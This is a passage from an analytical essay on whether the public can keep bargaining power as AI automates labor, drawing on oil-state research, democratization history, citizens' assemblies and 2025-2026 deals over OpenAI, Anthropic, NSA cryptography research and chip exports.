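The example also holds output at 100, but advanced AI is expected to raise it. If output tripled to 300 and 20 percent of it still needed people, a successful strike would stop 60, the expected loss would again be 18, and the rulers would concede a demand that cost 12. They would refuse one that had grown with the economy and now cost 36. Labor might therefore still be able to win a fixed sum long after it could no longer win a constant share of output, and in a fast-growing economy the difference would be very large. The share of output that needs human labor can also differ from the share of income that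 goes to wages, because a small crew that keeps the electricity on can stop far more output than it earns. The unions' leverage therefore depends partly on which jobs AI takes last.

### What oil states can and cannot show

No country has yet run without workers, so pessimists look for evidence in countries whose governments have needed little tax from them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of such countries to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others.

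The evidence on oil and democracy is disputed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that heavy oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and outside it. He argued that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces, which is close to the worry about AI. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil countries differ from others in too many ways for such a comparison to establish a cause. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources.

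Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that evidence in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had held back moves to democracy, but only since the 1970s, when governments in oil countries took over profits that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, the harm comes when the government captures the income. AI profits currently go to private companies, and the usual remedy, a large tax or a public fund, would bring the money into government hands. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point from theory, arguing that a state depends on the citizens it taxes, but that this dependence reverses when citizens live on the state's AI revenue.

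Norway has such a fund, worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and remains a democracy. But it had an honest civil service and had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the essays' example of failure, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That objection is fair, but it is weaker against a study of many countries. Venezuela is harder for the pessimists to explain, because its democracy was new in 1958. The country depended on oil and still held competitive elections for the next four decades.

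Dictatorships have varied as well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each of them for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) list Oman among the oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil rulers built welfare states if they faced a credible threat of revolt and otherwise kept the money. Omanis therefore got benefits without control, as German workers had in the 1880s. Drago and Laine expect the public to lose even this way of getting benefits, since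 a ruler with advanced AI could see a revolt coming and would have little to fear from it.

These cases count against the claim that a government with its own income will always abandon democracy. They suggest that AI revenue is more dangerous where people do not yet have democratic institutions, as in China, than where they do, as in the United States. But they test only part of the theory. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still has to tax people and businesses, and oil never replaced Norway's nurses, police officers or conscripts. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers, but nobody knows how one would fare if the state needed hardly anyone's taxes or work.

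### What could take the place of the strike

The labor theory has difficulty explaining the political power of retired people. They cannot strike, they seldom serve in armies, and many draw more from the state than they pay in. The theory implies that politicians could easily ignore them, yet Carvalho, who thinks today's welfare states are unaffordable, regards ending Social Security, the US public pension, as politically unthinkable. Pensioners vote, and politicians who want to keep their jobs respond. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, so the workers' leverage backs the pensioners' votes. That may be right, but the example at least shows that a group that cannot stop production can keep a very large transfer for decades.

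Elections bind only if the loser leaves office, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree. Qureshi told Hadshar that people who had fought for generations to win the vote would find its removal outrageous. Hadshar agreed that an outright repeal was unlikely in the United States, so she worries about captured candidates instead. The Royal Swedish Academy observes that once a country becomes a democracy, parties and unions grow, people fight to protect what they have built, and the public has more control over the army. It adds that all 27 countries that were democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, though this comparison leaves out Germany's twelve years under Hitler. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson dropped their earlier assumption that the vote is permanent. They argue that democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup because it redistributes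 wealth, and that very unequal countries may swing back and forth between regimes.

An election therefore seems able to bind those in power without a strike as long as enough officials, judges and soldiers insist on the result, and powerful people remain divided enough to need voters' support against each other. Automating government would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. The remedy is eccentric but fits Hadshar's scenario well, because legislators chosen by lot don't need a nomination that someone could capture. There is only a short record so far of what voters have won over AI.

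Ownership could also replace wages as a source of power. People who lose their salaries might hold shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, and their income from those shares would not depend on being useful to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich this way and still lose influence as AI systems made more of the decisions about where money goes. Shares with votes would let people replace the managers, whereas a dividend alone would leave them waiting for a check, like Hadshar's contented voters. A government could cut payments from a fund it runs by changing one law, but taking shares from millions of separate accounts would be slower and far more visible. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI services sold to final consumers, in the country where they use them. This would tie part of a government's revenue to its residents' spending again, though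 rather circularly if the government had given them the money to spend.

AI might also help the public organize. Acemoglu and Robinson set aside the problem that each person may stay home because he expects everyone else to, but this is often the main obstacle to real revolts and strikes. Hadshar thinks that AI tools might let a majority coordinate faster than ever before. In the strike example, with 20 percent of output still needing people, the rulers concede once the chance of success rises above 0.6. Better organization could therefore make up for a large loss of economic importance, but not a total one, because if no output needs human labor, the rulers lose nothing even from a strike that is certain to succeed. Hadshar acknowledges that the same tools would also help plotters and the police, and Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before it does much to help them coordinate.

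All the pessimistic accounts share that expectation about timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the people who stand to lose their leverage still have it, and they could use some of it to slow the change. By the numbers in the strike example, workers who delay automation at 60 percent keep their promised 12 for as long as the delay lasts, and gain time to turn it into votes or shares.

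## The view that ordinary democratic politics can reach the bargain

The third position holds that people who can still slow AI can use that leverage to get into the negotiations. It has two versions. In one, ignoring the public becomes so damaging that developers and governments have to deal with it. In the other, developers and governments invite citizens in and usually choose the question for discussion. Both take time, so both depend on how fast AI develops and spreads.

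### Entry by force

El Salvador and South Africa offer perhaps the best evidence that outsiders can force a bargain. The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below*, describes both as oligarchic societies in which the rich relied on the state to coerce their workers. Black South Africans needed a pass to live in a city, and those who lost their jobs for union activism could lose the pass too. In El Salvador, death squads tied to the security forces tortured labor activists and made them disappear. Employers feared that democracy would raise taxes and end their supply of cheap, obedient labor.

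Neither opposition won outright. In Wood's account, the security forces could contain the insurgencies but not end them. Years of mobilization produced what Wood calls an "insurgent counter-elite", leaders whose consent any lasting settlement would need. Strikes, boycotts, sabotage, sanctions and guerrilla attacks kept reducing business owners' income, until many decided they would do better under democracy. They pressed the government to negotiate, which strengthened the officials who already wanted to.

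In South Africa this took about twenty years. Black workers struck on an unprecedented scale in the early 1970s, and protest spread through the townships after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976. The government responded with repression and limited reforms, and trade unionists used the reforms to build a militant movement. A second wave of township protest began in 1984 and ended in apparent defeat in 1986, when the government declared a state of emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists. But the repression brought tighter foreign sanctions, and business executives began talking to the African National Congress, the banned liberation movement. President F. W. de Klerk legalized it in 1990 and released Nelson Mandela. South Africans of all races voted in April 1994.

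In both countries, the insurgents won the vote but had to give up most of their economic program, while the rich accepted elections in return for constitutional protection of their wealth. This exchange was possible because neither side could produce anything without the other, as Wood's article *An Insurgent Path to Democracy* also stresses. In many other civil wars, the enemies have no joint income to recover by making peace.

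The Salvadoran insurgents also used their leverage after signing the peace agreement of January 1992. Thirteen days later, government forces arrested the leaders of a peasant cooperative that had occupied a large estate. Guerrilla commanders then slowed their troops' move to the agreed ceasefire areas until the government released the leaders and suspended further evictions. They could hold the government to its promises because they had not finished carrying out their own. A town that approved a data center in stages would keep similar leverage over the company building it.

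The investors, cloud companies and corporate customers whose money frontier developers need would be the counterparts of the South African business executives. The public would only have to keep a developer's costs high until these backers urged it to settle. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 billion at 6 percent to build a data center. Each month of delay costs it $50 million in interest, so it should accept a one-time demand for $200 million only if it expects opponents to hold up the project for more than four months.

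Wood's mechanism depends on the two sides needing each other, and the pessimists expect AI to end that mutual need. A developer that needed few workers and few paying customers could hold out much longer than a South African mine owner. Foreign pressure also helped, through sanctions on South Africa and through United Nations and American involvement in the Salvadoran talks. A company backed by the world's strongest government would have less foreign pressure to fear.

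*Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney, 1995) helps show how typical these two countries are by comparing eleven democracies established between 1848 and 1931 with seven established after Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974. Collier and Mahoney came close to crediting political leaders with the early transitions and workers with the later ones, the reverse of what many scholars had argued. Switzerland became a democracy in 1848, before it had any industrial labor organization, and Italy's government gave workers the vote to gain support for a war in Libya. Unions demanded democracy in all seven later cases, and in Spain, Peru and Argentina their protests destabilized the regime.

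Peru is the clearest example. On July 19, 1977, the country's first general strike since 1919 paralyzed industry in Lima, and the strikers' demands included basic democratic freedoms. The next month, the military government lifted a state of emergency and announced elections for an assembly to write a constitution. The change of mind that Wood describes took weeks instead of decades, as members of the economic elite began to argue that only a return to democracy would restore order and growth.

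Labor had less control elsewhere, as in Chile, where the military largely followed its own timetable. Collier and Mahoney relied on other scholars' accounts of each country and called their interpretations preliminary. However, Fishman (2001), reviewing Collier's later book, *Paths toward Democracy*, thought it made a powerful case that labor had been far more decisive than scholars usually assumed. A larger limitation is that the 1995 comparison stops when rulers decide to hold elections and leaves out what the parties then negotiated, so it shows that strikes can force a bargain to begin but offers little evidence about whether the strikers got good terms.

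An AI equivalent would be a strike or protest wave that convinced a government it could not keep order without new rules. The organizations behind it would have to exist already. Portugal's main union federation dated from 1970, so it was ready to act when the dictatorship fell four years later. The early democracies suggest the public could also get in without a strike, if a party that needs votes takes up AI because no other party has. But governments can also respond to pressure by appealing to nationalism. Argentina's generals first responded to labor protest by invading the Falkland Islands, and a government under pressure over AI could invoke the race with China.

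The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in 1997 that popular movements don't have to be moderate for a democratic transition to succeed. Her argument challenges a reply that defenders of pacts might make, that pressure backfires unless the movements behind it moderate their demands. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler 2011) notes that much of the research had treated radical popular organizations as a threat to transitions. One of Bermeo's cases was Portugal, which Di Palma had used as a warning. Strikes spread there after the 1974 coup, but the country held free elections in April 1975. Radicals tried to seize power that November, yet Portugal adopted a democratic constitution in 1976. Collier and Mahoney think the unrest may even have helped keep the officers to their promise of elections.

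Bermeo argues that powerful people can tolerate radicals in the streets if they expect them to lose at the polls. Portugal's Communists, for example, did badly in the April 1975 election. The same reasoning could apply to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centers in the United States. The demand need not ruin a bargain if developers expect Congress to settle on something milder, and it might make a licensing law look attractive to them. If they expected the halt to pass, they would have more reason to act first. Schwedler points out that "moderate" often just means someone who accepts reforms that leave the powerful in place. Admitting only moderates to the talks could therefore settle much of the outcome in advance.

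Others put more weight on what movements do after the opening. *When Civil Resistance Succeeds* (Pinckney 2018) presents statistical evidence that nonviolent resistance promotes democracy, along with case studies of Nepal, Zambia and Brazil. The benefit depends on activists keeping supporters mobilized while moving from all-or-nothing struggle to building institutions. This qualifies Bermeo's argument but does not overturn it, since radical pressure may start talks even if it cannot conclude them. *Parties, Movements, and the Making of Democracy* (Bermeo and Yashar) describes a similar division of labor, in which movements usually lead the demand for an opening and allied parties take over once there is an election to fight. Protesters might stop a data center alone, but they would need a party to write their terms into law.

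### Entry by invitation

The invited version usually borrows from the citizens' assembly. Organizers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them a question, let them hear from experts and debate, and ask for a recommendation. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens in Ireland recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on nearly all abortions. Parliament had chosen the question and the assembly could only advise, but its recommendation led to a binding referendum the next year, in which voters ended the ban.

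AI developers began experimenting with public consultation in 2023. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot to follow and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and used the result to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave, but OpenAI kept all its authority over its own decisions.

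*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for judging such efforts, called the Democracy Levels. It describes control passing in steps from a company or government to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on how AI may persuade people |
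|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Citizens make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Writes a full decision, which the company can veto only by a procedure fixed in advance | Citizens' rules take effect unless the company uses that procedure |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if it can |
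| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and makes binding decisions | The planned release of a new model triggers the process |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes run | Public bodies that check one another decide when to reopen the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums, which consult representative groups of people about AI. By this test, OpenAI's program would be at L1 at most. Anthropic could have reached L2 by fixing in advance how it would edit and accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 by committing to adopt them.

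A higher level does not always mean more democracy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts, reaches L4 on individual posts because its rulings bind the company. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board can only advise on general policy. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the company can bind itself. Giving binding power to a badly run process could do more harm than asking it for advice.

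The main objection is that these exercises leave the important choices with the host. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal raised it early, in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They wrote that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs has already decided which questions are open. They expect investors to set the agenda when the public interest conflicts with profit, for instance over what data to train on. Lazar and Pascal would first ask the public whether to build artificial general intelligence at all, and they cite human cloning as proof that societies can refuse a technology. If the public agreed to build it, they would want a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

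They are right about the experiments so far. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI influenced how a model answered questions but had no say over any of the founding terms. They also had nothing to withhold, so Anthropic would have lost little by ignoring them. Such consultations may improve a product without making participants parties to the bargain.

The objection has less force at the top of the scale, because L5 would give the public control over how the terms can change. Getting there is difficult because a company would have to give up power irreversibly, which is the commitment problem again. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to share some decisions, because doing so would harm them far less than regulation, a forced breakup or the loss of public trust. That reason holds only while those threats are credible, so companies will probably give the public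 a larger role when they fear that it could force its way in anyway.

Invitations have some advantages over legislation. An assembly can include people from many countries, which partly addresses Schmitter's worry about who belongs to the public. Ovadya and colleagues add that developers know their systems better than regulators do and can act sooner, while politicians may want to entrench their power. A company could hold several assemblies in the time it takes a legislature to pass a law, which might matter a great deal if AI develops quickly.

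### How much time politics has

The most prominent argument that there is time for ordinary politics to work comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and the newsletter of the same name. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, most slowly where mistakes could kill people, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, workers would keep their leverage through many elections, and legislatures could respond to harms as they appeared.

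The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

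Peru's rulers promised elections within weeks of the general strike, but Peruvians did not get an elected government until 1980. El Salvador had more than a decade of civil war before its settlement, and South Africa took longer still. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, even Peru's pace might be too slow. After the November 2026 midterms, the next presidential election is in November 2028, by which time AI may have taken over AI research. Erdil's median would leave time for presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and for a movement that needed ten years to grow.

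These forecasts are partly about different things, since the AI Futures Project predicts when a capability will exist and Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with its use. A hospital might need until 2040 to reorganize around an AI system that existed in 2027, and its nurses could still strike in the meantime. But an AI that can replace the best AI researchers would first be useful to its developer, which could use it without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. The developer might then get so far ahead that it no longer needed a bargain. Slow adoption therefore protects labor's leverage better than it protects the public's chance to write rules for AI developers.

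Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this confuses intelligence with power. In their view, a system becomes powerful only by acting in the world, where people can restrict what it does. That may hold for an ordinary company, but it is less reassuring if the developer works with a government that could remove the restrictions. It seems unwise to wait for visible job losses before settling who controls the leading developers, because these forecasts are so far apart. The AI Futures Project also makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, so governments could still affect the timetable if they acted soon.

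### What parties have done with the issue

Politicians have begun to talk about AI, though not much. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), Chueri and Törnberg analyzed 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The sample is not random, because they could include only parliaments that publish usable records of individual speeches.

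A keyword search in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model, which was not given the speakers' parties, recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. A human coder checked 538 speeches, and the model's answers matched the coder's 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, agreement with a second coder was 85.8 percent.

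Speeches that might concern AI rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. About one speech in 520 therefore dealt with AI and work in 2023, and about one in 175 in early 2026.

Compensation made up only 2.3 percent of the responses that speakers proposed, although political economists would have expected parties to argue mainly about compensating the losers. The category included income support, shorter working hours and basic income. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough people who see themselves as losers from AI to form a constituency. Most parliaments have therefore barely discussed the questions that OpenAI's paper addresses with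 its proposals for a shorter week and a public wealth fund.

The parties disagree most about what AI means for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat, and the party family's main response was regulation. Greens also leaned toward seeing a threat but divided evenly between regulating AI and promoting it. Social democrats, the historic allies of organized labor, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and favored adoption overall. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of their speeches that took a clear view. Governing parties favored adoption more than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

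Even the calls for regulation often concerned issues other than control of AI. Copyright, creative work and the media accounted for 36.1 percent of them, and protection against job loss for 27.2 percent. Only 13.0 percent concerned management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight. The analysis leaves out AI speeches unrelated to work, so it may miss debates about licensing or safety. Speeches are also a poor guide to what parliaments will pass.

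Still, the results support a modest version of the third position. Parties have started to disagree about AI before mass unemployment has forced them to, but most of the larger ones are on the same side. Chueri and Törnberg cite surveys in which people support slowing technological change or protecting jobs from it, and they think the public may be more uneasy than party positions reflect. A party could seek votes by responding to that unease. The radical right may be best placed to do so, since workers exposed to automation are already more likely to support it, but it has so far left the issue to left-wing parties.

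## Who has bargained over AI so far, and who was absent

Companies and officials were already settling parts of the question of who should control AI among themselves while most parliaments were barely discussing it. Their deals of 2025 and 2026 can be used to test how many parties have to agree before founding terms can take effect. Others have to bargain with a party if they give something up, or change their plans, because of what it could withhold. Attendance at meetings is weak evidence of this, since a government can invite a group out of courtesy.

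### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a company to raise money from investors. In December 2024 its board proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. The corporation would run all the AI work. The nonprofit would own shares and fund charitable work but lose control of the technology.

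Four parties could have held up OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion and held rights to OpenAI's technology that a new structure could not simply cancel. SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round, could invest much less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have asked a court to stop the change.

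EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, had none of these powers. It petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025 a separate group that included former OpenAI employees and law professors asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. On May 5 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and said it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

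The parties finished the bargain on October 28, 2025. Microsoft got about 27 percent of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Under the old contract, OpenAI's board could decide alone that the company had built artificial general intelligence, a decision that would have cut Microsoft off from later technology. An independent panel of experts now has to confirm any such decision.

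The attorneys general obtained terms on oversight. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the corporation's directors must consider the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

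EyesOnOpenAI got much less than it wanted. It had asked for the charity's assets to go to a nonprofit that was truly independent of the company, but the foundation and the corporation began with almost identical boards. The coalition can fairly claim some credit for preserving the nonprofit's control, although nobody outside the talks can say how much, because the attorneys general had their own reasons to object. The coalition had nothing OpenAI needed, so its influence depended on the attorneys general, two elected officials who could go to court. This is roughly how the third position expects the public to gain a say in the negotiations.

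OpenAI and Microsoft can rewrite their contract whenever both agree. The notice requirement makes the safety terms harder to change quietly, but only if someone in the offices of the two attorneys general keeps monitoring them. OpenAI's users and the residents of the other 48 states had no comparable official to petition.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company would not allow unrestricted military use because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon a few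 hours later.

The timing of that deal suggests that a single developer has limited leverage. If, for example, Claude is worth 100 to the department and the next-best model is worth 90, Anthropic's refusal withholds only the difference of 10. The department would have had to bargain if every leading developer had refused the same uses, but nobody could speak for all of them the way the party and union leaders Di Palma describes could speak for their followers. Competition between developers, which might protect the public from one dominant company, also made it easier for the government to get its terms.

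*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes measures that ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it. These penalties went so far beyond the disputed contract that they came close to imposing terms on the company. Anthropic sued in March. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had acted illegally, writing that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

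Lin's order blocked the penalties permanently but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Anthropic therefore won the right to refuse without punishment, but not the terms it had held out for. Even that right is uncertain, because the government was expected to fight the ruling, as Huamani reported. In a separate and narrower case, the federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The court read the procurement statute so broadly that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

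A legislature might be expected to have a view on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In this case, a company raised these issues in one contract negotiation, a rival settled them in another, and two courts mainly considered how far the government could go in punishing a supplier. The people whom the military might watch or fire on had no part at any stage, and the terms can change with the next contract, without a vote.

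### The cryptography pause

A few months later the government and the developers were on much better terms. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones, had learned that AI was getting unexpectedly good at the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) traced private talks with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google back to the summer of 2026. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the Trump administration asked them to pause.

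The fullest account is a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused this research, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for the research, limit what commercial users could do with AI in cryptography, and see any significant discovery first. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal rules or which agency would enforce them. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had stopped.

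On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would withhold their methods and exact timelines. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That would be an odd view to cite if they had agreed to a pause.

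Each side had something to withhold. The companies had the discoveries, which they could have published, and the models that made them. The NSA had its authority, its knowledge of codes, and apparently considerable influence over releases. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies gave up research time and some freedom to publish. In return they got a say in how the government warned the public, and government backing for a faster move to new encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. Of the American cases, this is the closest to a pact because both sides accepted limits on what they could do, but nobody has published terms or a mutual guarantee.

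Banks, hospitals, foreign governments and everyone who sends a private message depend on the encryption in question, but none of them is known to have taken part in the talks. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The usual argument for private talks justifies secrecy about the mathematics, but hardly about the existence of the pause or the fact that officials were turning back models. The public learned about both from journalists.

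Some people whose cooperation the plan needs were missing too. Wheatley (2026) pointed out in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the developers employ researchers from many countries, and that a clearance rule could shut foreign staff out of work they wrote themselves. Chinese laboratories had not agreed to anything, and some experts put their best models only about 90 days behind the American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If he is right, three companies and one agency are too few to make the deal work for long.

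### Chips and the Gulf

Bargaining over chips involves fewer companies and more governments. The US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips Nvidia may export and can withhold licenses. Nvidia designs the chips most developers want, and it argued that a ban would only send Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits on sales to China. By August, Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in return for licenses. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government took 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider these sales case by case.

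China had leverage because it could refuse to buy American AI chips. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, then discouraged Chinese companies from ordering it. China could also withhold rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. After it announced new controls on them in October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and both governments suspended some of their latest export restrictions. Limiting compute therefore depended on Chinese restraint as well as American decisions.

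Congress played little part in these decisions, though they concerned who may build advanced AI, the first of the founding terms. Critics objected that the revenue share looked like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. A president can tighten or loosen the terms within weeks because they rest on licenses and announcements. Lawmakers may still insist on a say. In the first week of December 2026, they "laid into" Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a series of hearings, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

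Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are more encouraging examples for countries without a frontier developer. Both have money, cheap energy, land, and governments that can approve a data center quickly. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to build one gigawatt of it. In exchange, the Emirates promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home. Chip exports followed more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

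The US government wanted its Gulf partners to distance themselves from China as well as provide money. G42 had already cut its Chinese ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The United States also kept more bargaining power after the announcement, because a campus needs new chips every few years and each shipment may need a US license. Emiratis and Saudis cannot vote out the people who made these deals, and most of the workers who build and run such sites are foreigners with even less say. A country can therefore gain a place in the negotiations without its public gaining a role in them.

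### A private draft and three public bills

The talks so far have been between executives and officials, occasionally with a court or an attorney general involved. Lawmaking should be more open, since legislators publish and debate bills, but in 2026 a frontier developer wrote the first draft of one.

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential AI bill among members of Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before the House, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators who tested models would not have needed a license. The draft would also have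 overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The safety advocates who protested had no votes in Congress and no contracts to cancel, but they could withhold their approval, which mattered to Anthropic. Hashim noted that the company has long presented itself as the developer that would accept costly rules, and has reasoned that a leading position in AI would give it influence in Washington to argue for them. A developer that had never claimed to care about safety could have ignored the criticism. The promise was also limited, as far as the public knows, to the clause on state laws. Without the leak, the advocates would have had no chance to object before legislators decided.

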